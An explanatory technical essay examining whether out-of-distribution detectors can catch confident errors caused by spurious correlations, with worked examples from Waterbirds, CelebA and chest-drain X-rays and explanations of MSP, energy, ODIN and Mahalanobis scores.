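# Out-of-distribution detection as a safeguard against errors from spurious correlations

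## Shortcuts, confident errors and the case for a detector

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a set of methods for spotting inputs that differ from a model's training data. A detector scores each input. If the score is too low, the system abstains, which means it withholds the model's prediction and passes the input to a person or a fallback. Abstention is appealing partly because it might catch the confident mistakes a model makes when a pattern in its training data stops holding.

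Researchers call a pattern of this kind a spurious correlation. It links the label to a nuisance, a feature irrelevant to the task, such as the background of a photograph. The link holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on the nuisance to predict the label has learned a shortcut. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace many such correlations to how people assemble datasets. Some groups of examples far outnumber others, or the sample is so small that several rules fit it equally well. They cite pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens in X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

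### From logits to confidence

Take a neural network that sorts photographs into two classes, waterbird and landbird. Its last layer produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax formula turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4 for waterbird and 0 for landbird give probabilities of about 98% and 2%. The model predicts the class with the larger probability, and people usually treat that probability as the model's confidence.

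The probabilities always add up to one over the classes the model has, with none left for "neither". Given a photograph of a boat, the model therefore has to split the probability between waterbird and landbird, and it can assign 98% to waterbird. A confidence of 98% also does not necessarily mean that the model is right 98 times in 100. A model is well calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns a probability *p* for a class, a fraction *p* belong to that class.

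### What ordinary training rewards

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average loss over the training examples (empirical risk minimisation). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. A correct answer given with 98% probability has a loss of about 0.02, and a wrong answer given with 98% probability has a loss of about 4. The average loss does not depend on how the network reaches its answers, so the network can learn to use any feature that lowers it.

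Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that makes the consequences easy to see. For Waterbirds they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. That percentage is the correlation strength. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting training images:

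| | Over land | Over water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) correctly. The other 240 images form the minority groups, in which a bird of a known class appears over the background that is unusual for that class. The core feature is the bird itself, for instance the shape of its beak, and a rule based on it could classify all 4,795 images correctly.

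With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training image correctly. On new images, it scored 97.3% on average, weighted to match the training mix, and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst-group score was 6.7%. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on its worst group, so the network was very close to such a rule after one pass.

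*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a task in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule about animals and a rule about backgrounds fit that data equally well, and training tends to settle on whichever feature is more salient. In Waterbirds, training favours the background even though 240 photographs contradict the background rule, which makes the bird the better predictor. This is usually called simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to favour simple patterns over intricate ones. The term names the behaviour more than it explains it, but there are now a few serious attempts at an explanation.

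*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear model with 300 inputs. One input is the core feature, which always equals the label (plus or minus one). Another is the shortcut, which agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times larger. The other 298 are noise. Cross-entropy training pushes such a model towards the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by at least a fixed margin. Training favours the shortcut because, being ten times larger, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the output. The shortcut points to the wrong label on the exceptions, and the model corrects these errors by fitting the noise in each exception, in effect memorising it. As with Waterbirds, the model in the experiment classified all the training examples correctly, including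 the exceptions, but did poorly on new exceptions. Its accuracy on new data was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not.

That argument depends heavily on the factor of ten. Puli and colleagues included it to mimic the observation that networks learn shortcuts first, so their result shows what follows once a shortcut is easy to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) don't use such a factor in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their data, every input is plus or minus one. The label depends on whether two particular inputs differ, so neither is informative alone, while a third input agrees with the label in most examples. They proved that a two-layer network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. The loss on most examples is then small, which leaves little pressure to improve, and the true rule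 stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input agrees with the label and to zero on the rest, with roughly as much data as would be enough to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

The theorem applies only if the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, but in Waterbirds the share is fixed at 5%. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule while also keeping the shortcut. A worst-group score of 60% seems closer to this outcome than to the theorem's.

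The amount of data should also affect how strongly a model favours shortcuts. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which must include both the rule and the labels it fails to predict. With few examples, a crude rule plus its exceptions is shorter. As examples accumulate, so do the exceptions, and at some point the more complex rule gives the shorter description. Training settings matter as well. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger update steps reduced reliance on shortcuts across a range of datasets and architectures. Shortcut learning is therefore a strong tendency of ordinary training, but its strength varies with the training settings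 and probably with the amount of data.

The same process helps explain why the errors are confident. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches one, so training keeps increasing the logits of examples the model already classifies correctly. If those logits depend mainly on the background, the model also gives a landbird over water a large logit for waterbird.

CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, also recurs in this literature. In the version used by Sagawa and colleagues, the label is blond or dark hair and the nuisance attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) instead uses grey or non-grey hair as the label, and men make up 82.9%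 of the grey-haired training images.

The coloured-digit datasets start from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and add colour as the nuisance. Ming and colleagues use the classes 0 and 1, with 0 mostly on red or purple backgrounds and 1 mostly on green or pink. Barsbey and colleagues use a version in which the digit itself is coloured.

### The chest drain

The best-known medical shortcut arose unintentionally from the treatment of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a thin tube that shows up on an X-ray. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a patient who already has a drain.

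Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test set and measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapses with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure mostly reflected the easier cases, because 80% of the collapses in the test set had a drain. The network did worse on cases without a drain, even though an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually benign.

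Later studies have repeatedly found the same gap. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), which covers newer models trained on images and text, reports that all but one performed better on images with drains on its adjusted precision-recall measure.

A gap alone does not prove a shortcut, because lungs with chest drains might have larger collapses. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) partly ruled this out by testing eight large pre-trained models on only the smallest quarter of collapses. With a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model, the best one detected 96.7% of these when a drain was present. Without a drain, all eight did no better than guessing. After further training of the whole model, the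 best figure without a drain was 72.0%. Models were also asked to outline the collapse, and did poorly with or without a drain, so the drain did not make the collapse itself easier to see. The gap in detection is therefore hard to explain unless the models were relying on the drain.

The most recent evidence is more mixed. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found only a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for MedCLIP, a medical image-and-text model. I would not treat that gap as evidence either way, because software had assigned the drain labels for the healthy images, and three of the five images the team inspected by eye contained a drain despite a "no drain" label. The classifier was overconfident on images both with and without drains.

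### Adding a detector

Detectors are attractive because many of them work without anyone naming the nuisance first, and engineers can attach them to a model that is already trained. Retraining a model to ignore a nuisance usually requires someone to name it, and nobody had labelled the drains until a radiologist noticed the pattern.

Ming and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a boat on water. The boat is neither a waterbird nor a landbird, but its background is familiar, so a model that relies on backgrounds can call it a waterbird with high confidence. When they tested Waterbirds classifiers on pictures of water and land scenes, the classifiers labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. A detector that flagged these pictures as out-of-distribution would let the system withhold those answers.

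The detector usually scores each input using the model's outputs or internal features, with a higher score meaning that the input is more like the training data. The system accepts inputs that score at or above a threshold and flags the rest. Engineers typically set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs, those drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

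A common measure of a detector's quality is FPR95, the false positive rate when the threshold accepts 95% of inputs from the familiar distribution. A lower rate is better. Suppose a detector scores 20 birds from the familiar distribution and 10 boats. A threshold that accepts 95% of the birds accepts 19 of them. If 4 of the 10 boats also score above that threshold, the FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC uses no threshold. It is the share of bird-boat pairs, here 200, in which the bird scores higher than the boat. Suppose each of the 6 flagged boats scores below 19 of the 20 birds, and each of the 4 accepted boats scores below 14. The bird then scores higher in 114 + 56 = 170 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 85%, where 50% is chance, even though the detector accepts 4 of the 10 boats.

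The case for using a detector against shortcut errors rests on three premises:

1. Shortcut errors occur on inputs outside the training distribution.
2. A detector flags those inputs.
3. Withholding the flagged predictions removes the errors at an acceptable cost.

The following sections test each premise against the evidence. The first depends on what counts as "outside". A boat clearly does, but a landbird over water is a known class in an unusual setting, with 184 examples in the training set. The second has to be measured, and the result may depend on which inputs the experimenters choose. The third requires weighing the errors a system avoids against the correct predictions it withholds and the extra work it creates for people. In a hospital, for example, staff would have to read every flagged X-ray themselves.

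## Which inputs count as outside the training distribution

A Waterbirds classifier that relies on backgrounds can mistake a boat on a lake, or a sparrow over that lake, for a waterbird. The argument for using an out-of-distribution detector holds only if both pictures are outside the training distribution. The boat picture is outside it under any common definition, but the sparrow picture is outside it under only some researchers' definitions.

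In this literature, a distribution assigns a probability to each pairing of an image *x* with a label *y*. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish two ways it can change between training and use. Semantic shift introduces new classes, such as boats, for which the classifier has no correct answer. Covariate shift changes the inputs but keeps the classes, as when drawings replace photographs. Authors usually add that covariate shift leaves $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, unchanged. Mainstream OOD detection looks for semantic shift.

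These terms are too coarse to distinguish inputs that contain a shortcut from inputs that don't. A boat on water and a cat on a sofa both count as semantic shift, but only the boat has a background that the classifier has learned to link to a label. Sorting inputs separately by class and by nuisance, which here is the background, helps make this distinction.

### Class and nuisance

Ming and colleagues write each image as

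$$\mathbf{x} = \tau(\mathbf{z}_{\text{inv}}, \mathbf{z}_e)$$

where $\mathbf{z}_{\text{inv}}$ stands for the core features, $\mathbf{z}_e$ for the environmental features (the nuisance) and $\tau$ for whatever process turns the two into pixels. The in-distribution is the union of the images from every training environment, which for Waterbirds means land and water. An OOD input has the features of some class $\bar{y}$ that is not among the training labels. If its environment is familiar, it is a spurious OOD input, $\tau(\mathbf{z}_{\bar{y}}, \mathbf{z}_e)$, like the boat on water. If its environment $\bar{e}$ is new as well, it is a non-spurious OOD input, $\tau(\mathbf{z}_{\bar{y}}, \mathbf{z}_{\bar{e}})$, like a cat indoors.

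Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the same division with sets. Let $\mathcal{Y}_{tr}$ be the set of labels and $\mathcal{Z}_{tr}$ the set of nuisance values that appear in training. An input is OOD if its label $y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{tr}$. An OOD input whose nuisance value $z \in \mathcal{Z}_{tr}$ is a shared-nuisance OOD input, their term for a spurious OOD input.

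| | Nuisance seen in training | Nuisance not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Class seen in training | Waterbird over water: classify. Landbird over water: classify, though a shortcut gets it wrong | Waterbird indoors: classify, if the model can |
| Class not seen in training | Boat on water (spurious OOD): reject | Cat indoors (non-spurious OOD): reject |

The bottom row is a simple case because the classifier has no label for a boat or a cat. Every answer it gives is an error, so rejecting these inputs never discards a correct answer. The first premise is therefore true for them. Detectors may still miss them, and the boat is much harder to detect than the cat.

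Researchers' test images fit the definitions loosely. For Waterbirds, Ming and colleagues' spurious OOD images are land and water scenes that need not contain boats, and for the hair-colour task they are pictures of bald men. Zhang and Ranganath make the scenes fit by treating "no bird" as a class. Results on these scenes may not carry over exactly to images of boats, because a network could respond to the boat's shape.

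The table also depends on how finely one divides classes and nuisances. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the water backgrounds in Waterbirds come from pictures of oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds come from pictures of bamboo and broadleaf forests. A sparrow in a desert has a familiar background if the nuisance is defined as "land", but a new one if it is defined as "forest".

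Whether a class counts as new can depend on what the classifier has learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, describe a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. A cat is a new class if the first label means "dog", but just an unfamiliar kind of animal if the classifier has in effect learned to tell animals from vehicles. To build a test set of clearly new classes for ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they removed whole branches of the category tree and then spent 26 hours checking what was left by hand. They had to drop pairs such as violin and viola, which people can hardly tell apart in a photograph.

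### A waterbird indoors

Under Zhang and Ranganath's definition, a waterbird in a living room is in-distribution because its label appears in training. They reason that a manufacturer wants to find defective products and has little interest in flagging a working product in a new setting. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, uses the same rule, so a blurry picture of a dog is in-distribution if "dog" is a training label.

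Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that rejecting such inputs contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data. In one of their benchmarks, they train a COVID-19 classifier on about 4,900 chest X-rays from a single image bank. They count chest X-rays from two other sources as in-distribution, and bone X-rays and CT scans as OOD. This seems right for a classifier meant for use at other hospitals, since it would be useless at a new hospital if the detector flagged every X-ray from there.

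Some researchers count inputs from known classes as OOD when they appear under new conditions. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), Anthony, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks and counted photographs with ink marks as OOD, even though the lesions belonged to known classes. Such marks can degrade a model's performance, and the file's metadata doesn't record them. The team present this only as a working definition because, they argue, nobody can fix an absolute boundary in advance without presupposing a perfect detector.

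The disagreement is hard to settle without looking at the model. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, tested classifiers on sketches of the ImageNet classes. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 24.1% of the sketches correctly. The largest version they tested of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, classified 59.6% correctly. Accepting every sketch would let through ResNet-50's wrong answers on about three quarters of them, while rejecting every sketch would discard CLIP's correct answers on more than half.

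So "classify" in the table describes what a good classifier should do with a waterbird indoors. A classifier that relies on backgrounds may do little better than guess, because a living room contains neither a lake nor a forest. If "outside" includes covariate shift, the first premise holds for these errors too, but a detector built to that definition also discards correct answers. It may even discard answers that the shift doesn't change. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's prediction stayed the same, but the photograph's rank under two recent detectors fell by nearly 40%.

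### A landbird over water

A picture of a landbird over water has a class and a nuisance feature, the water background, that both appear in the training data. How unusual the combination is depends on the correlation strength, *r*. At *r* = 0.9, one landbird in ten appears over water, so such pictures are rare but still belong to the training distribution. At *r* = 1.0, no landbirds appear over water, so such a picture is outside the training distribution. A classifier that relies entirely on the background labels the bird a waterbird in both cases.

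This is the main problem with the first premise. A perfect detector of distribution membership would accept the landbird at *r* = 0.9 and let the wrong answer through. The same problem arises with chest drains. In the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a fifth of the collapsed lungs in the test set had no drain, so untreated collapses are an ordinary part of the distribution and a membership detector should not flag them.

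The minority groups in Waterbirds are not out-of-distribution for a detector that scores one picture at a time, as detectors usually do, because every type of picture in the test set also occurs in training. The two sets differ in how common each type is. Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between land and water for testing. By the counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), landbirds make up 14.8% of the training pictures over water but 77.6% of the test pictures over water.

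This shift is a covariate shift, since the bird is visible in the picture and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. However, $P(y \mid z)$, the probability of the label given the background alone, changes. A classifier that correctly uses the whole picture would lose no accuracy, while one that uses only the background drops from 95% accuracy to 50%.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, have a useful vocabulary for this. Diversity shift arises from nuisance features that occur in only one of the two distributions, such as a living room. Correlation shift arises from nuisance features that occur in both but are linked to the labels differently. With *p* for the training distribution, *q* for the test distribution and $\mathcal{T}$ for the nuisance values found in both, they measure correlation shift as

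$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_y \left| p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z) \right| dz$$

With two equally common classes, two backgrounds, and *r* = 0.9 in training and 0.5 in testing, each background has probability 0.5 in both distributions. Given a background, the label probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. These changes total 0.8, and the correlation shift is half of that, 0.4. If *r* is 1.0 in training, the correlation shift is only slightly larger, at 0.5. Diversity shift is zero in both cases because testing introduces no new backgrounds.

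Zhang and Ranganath consider the family of distributions that differ from the training distribution only in the relationship between nuisance and label, with the condition that every combination possible in one is possible in all. Correlation strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 belong to the same family, but 1.0 does not. Their definition of an OOD input, however, depends only on the label. A landbird over water therefore counts as in-distribution even at *r* = 1.0, and a benchmark built on that definition would penalise a detector for flagging it.

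In practice, it is also hard to distinguish a correlation of exactly 1.0 from one slightly below it. Suppose the true correlation strength is 0.9999 and someone collects 4,795 pictures, the size of the Waterbirds training set. The expected number of exceptions is about 0.5, and the chance of getting none is roughly 62%. If there are none, landbirds over water belong to the distribution but are absent from the data, and no detector fitted to the data could distinguish this case from a correlation of exactly 1.0.

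Even when training includes exceptions, those may not cover the exceptions that appear later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports an experiment that changed the mix of bird species within a Waterbirds minority group. Most of the training methods meant to protect such groups did notably worse on the group where they were least accurate, and the accuracy of one method, PDE, fell by about 35%. The training set has only 56 waterbirds over land, so some species are bound to be scarce or missing among them.

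*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) gives an ordinary Waterbirds classifier's accuracy as 98.1% on the training mix, 88.1% when all four groups count equally, and 70.7% on its worst group. Every test picture shows a known class over a known background, so a perfect membership detector would accept them all. It would therefore remove none of the increase in error, from about 2% to about 12%, that occurs when the mix changes to equal group weights.

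A detector could try to flag rare inputs instead of foreign ones. The two minority groups make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set, and engineers commonly let a detector reject 5% of in-distribution inputs, so in principle it could reject exactly the minority groups. But flagging rare inputs is a different task, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) assign to anomaly detection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They point out that an input from a sparse region of the training distribution is not necessarily evidence of a shift. The detector would also have to detect the unusual pairing of bird and background, and it would flag rare pictures that the classifier gets right. A more direct way to look for minority groups is to compare several classifiers that fit the training data equally well and see where they disagree.

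### Defining "outside" by the model's errors

If the purpose is to catch errors, one can define the inputs to reject as those the model gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs on which a model *f* is correct its scope:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{ x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x) \}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. A perfect monitor accepts everything in the scope and rejects everything else. Averly and Chao use the same rule, accepting an input if $f(x) = y$ and rejecting it otherwise. Boats and indoor cats are always rejected, since no answer can be right. Waterbirds indoors and landbirds over water go through if the model classifies them correctly.

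This definition covers the minority groups directly. If the model calls a landbird over water a waterbird, the detector should reject the image, whether *r* is 0.9 or 1.0. The definition also avoids arguments about where a distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this difficulty by brightening the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they raised the brightness in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the images stop being in-distribution, but anyone with the labels can tell which predictions are wrong.

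They also measured how much the two definitions differ. They knew the source of each test image, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the errors it missed. In the median of 18 tests with unseen classes, it caught fewer than 93% of the model's errors. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were distorted versions of known classes or images altered to fool the model.

The 93% depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier makes 600 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test also includes 10,000 images of unseen classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. If it includes only 100, the detector catches 100 of 700, or 14%. A benchmark that is half unfamiliar images therefore overstates how well membership predicts error in settings where new classes are rare.

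Averly and Chao also found a smaller benefit when they set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar inputs that the model classifies correctly, instead of 95% of all familiar inputs. Misclassified inputs tend to have lower scores, so the threshold could be higher, and with ResNet-50 every detector they tried let through fewer images of unseen classes.

The definition also has drawbacks. The set of inputs to reject changes whenever someone retrains the model, so a benchmark needs new labels each time. Membership works better for some tasks, such as finding new categories to collect data on, where it matters whether a boat is new and not just whether the classifier got it wrong. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) separate the tasks for a related reason, assigning errors inside the training distribution to misclassification detection and inputs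 from elsewhere to OOD detection. That division is reasonable, but it means that success at OOD detection doesn't show that a model is protected against the landbird error.

It is also a very demanding target. In a two-class task, a monitor that flagged exactly the errors on birds would give a perfect bird classifier, because one could switch the answer whenever the monitor fired. Guérin and colleagues use this target mainly as a standard for evaluating monitors, and one can score the same detectors against either definition. They also suggest fitting monitors without the training images that the model gets wrong. With one simple monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%.

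The definition's main drawback for shortcuts is that it ignores why an answer is right. A classifier that recognises only water still labels a waterbird over water correctly, so the input is in scope and a perfect monitor accepts it. On a test set with the same mix as the training data, nearly every input is in scope and the shortcut stays hidden. The definition of failure in *TrustLoRA* (2025) has the same gap, because it never counts a correctly classified input of a known class as a failure.

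*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead counts an input as outside the scope of a model that helps aircraft land if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features that its final stage relies on. The system should then discard the prediction, even if the input looks normal and the model's confidence is high. On Waterbirds, such a rule could reject a prediction based only on the water, whether or not it was correct. But someone would first have to work out which internal features represent the bird and which represent the water, and by then they would probably have discovered that the model relies on the background.

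## How detectors score an input

Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score $S(x)$ of an input $x$. Almost all of them accept the input if $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$ and flag it otherwise.

Setting the threshold requires only familiar data. For the usual 95% acceptance rate, engineers use the 5th percentile of scores on familiar images that the classifier did not train on. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) used 48,365 ImageNet-1K validation images for this. The threshold keeps the false alarm rate at 5% as long as the mix of familiar images stays the same, but it does not limit the share of unfamiliar images that are accepted. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm changes no decision, because the threshold changes in the same way and only the order of the scores matters.

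### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, usually called the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k = \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is the probability a classifier assigns to its top class, and it is higher when that class stands out clearly from the others. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it is still used as one. They found that the probability on its own was a poor guide to whether an input was familiar, since a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on pictures of scenes, the AUROC was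 95%. The score did badly when the unfamiliar data resembled the familiar data. A model trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on weblogs, and the AUROC was only 61%.

The softmax formula depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a gap of 0.5 gives a probability of 62% whether the logits are 0.5 and 0 or 10 and 9.5. Two other scores keep the size of the logits. One is the maximum logit, $S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_k z_k$. The other is the energy score:

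$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The maximum logit and the energy score both measure how strongly the network responds to the input. The energy score lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, so with two classes the scores differ by at most about 0.69.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0 | 0.998 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
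| 0.5, 0 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 10, 9.5 | 0.62 | 10.00 | 10.47 |

Suppose the thresholds set from the familiar images are 0.9 for the MSP and 3 for the energy score. Both detectors accept the first input and flag the second. The MSP detector flags the third, while the energy detector gives it the highest score and accepts it. A photograph of a duck next to a sparrow might produce logits like those of the third input. Accepting it is reasonable if the aim is to find new kinds of objects, since both birds are familiar. If the aim is to avoid errors, flagging it makes more sense, because the classifier barely favors one label over the other.

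Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced the energy score as a replacement for the MSP in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define energy with a minus sign, so familiar inputs have low energy, and then negate it so that familiar inputs get high scores. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the same formula for energy but mistakenly describes unfamiliar inputs as having lower energy.

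Their argument for the energy score starts from an identity:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{max}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of the useful information. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset. The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence was 1.0 on the first and 0.99 on the second, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Switching from the MSP to the energy score cut the average FPR95 over six unfamiliar datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, so the benefit was mostly near the usual threshold. With CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the average FPR95 fell only from 80.4% to 73.6%.

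Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the input, meaning that common kinds of input score higher. Their derivation shows that training tends to raise the scores of the training examples, but the cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, so minimizing it doesn't ensure that common inputs score higher. For example, logits of 6 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and −3, and so the same loss, but the energy scores are 6.00 and 3.00. The case for the energy score is therefore mainly empirical.

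### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, took a different approach. Their method, ODIN, keeps the MSP but adds two steps. First, it divides every logit by a temperature $T$, often as large as 1,000:

$$S(x; T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At such a high temperature, the probabilities are almost equal, but the order of the scores can change. Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks gives a photograph of a dog logits of 6, 5 and −4, since dogs look more like cats than like trucks, and gives an unfamiliar image logits of 6, 4 and 4. At $T = 1$ the dog scores 0.73 and the unfamiliar image 0.79, although the dog should score higher. At $T = 1000$ the dog does score higher, with 0.3346 against 0.3338. A high temperature in effect ranks inputs by the average gap between the top logit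 and the others, which is 5.5 for the dog and 2 for the unfamiliar image. Liang and colleagues found that this gap tended to be larger for familiar images.

With two classes, there is only one gap between logits, so changing the temperature cannot change how inputs are ranked by their maximum softmax probability. Temperature scaling, one of ODIN's two components, therefore does not affect detection for a Waterbirds classifier, which has only two classes.

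The second step changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\big)$$

The detector then scores $\tilde{x}$ instead of $x$. For small $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues found that when a familiar and an unfamiliar image had the same score, the familiar one tended to have the larger gradient. The change therefore tends to raise the familiar image's score more, so the two scores now differ.

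For one CIFAR-10 network tested on small crops of ImageNet pictures, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, Liang and colleagues had chosen $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset, which is impossible when the unfamiliar inputs aren't known in advance. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter much, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) treats the need for such images as a flaw and proposes a way to choose $\varepsilon$ without them.

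The improvement also shrank when the new classes resembled the old ones. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the remaining 20 as unfamiliar inputs. FPR95 was 84.1% for the MSP and 81.1% for ODIN.

### Scores from the features

Just before computing the logits, the network represents each image as a long list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x)$. The last layer reduces this vector to one logit per class, two for Waterbirds, so output-based detectors can't use most of the information in it. Feature-based detectors instead compare the whole vector with the feature vectors of the training images.

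Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the distance to the nearest class mean. They compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which describes how feature vectors spread around their class means. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance:

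$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a given distance count for more in directions where the training images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the class mean along the first feature is one standard deviation away and scores −1. An image the same ordinary distance away along the second feature is four standard deviations away and scores −16.

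The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clouds lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The assumption is therefore compatible with a softmax classifier, but so are many other arrangements of the features. Their experiments provide more useful evidence, because assigning each image to the nearest class mean by the method's distance was about as accurate as using the original classifier.

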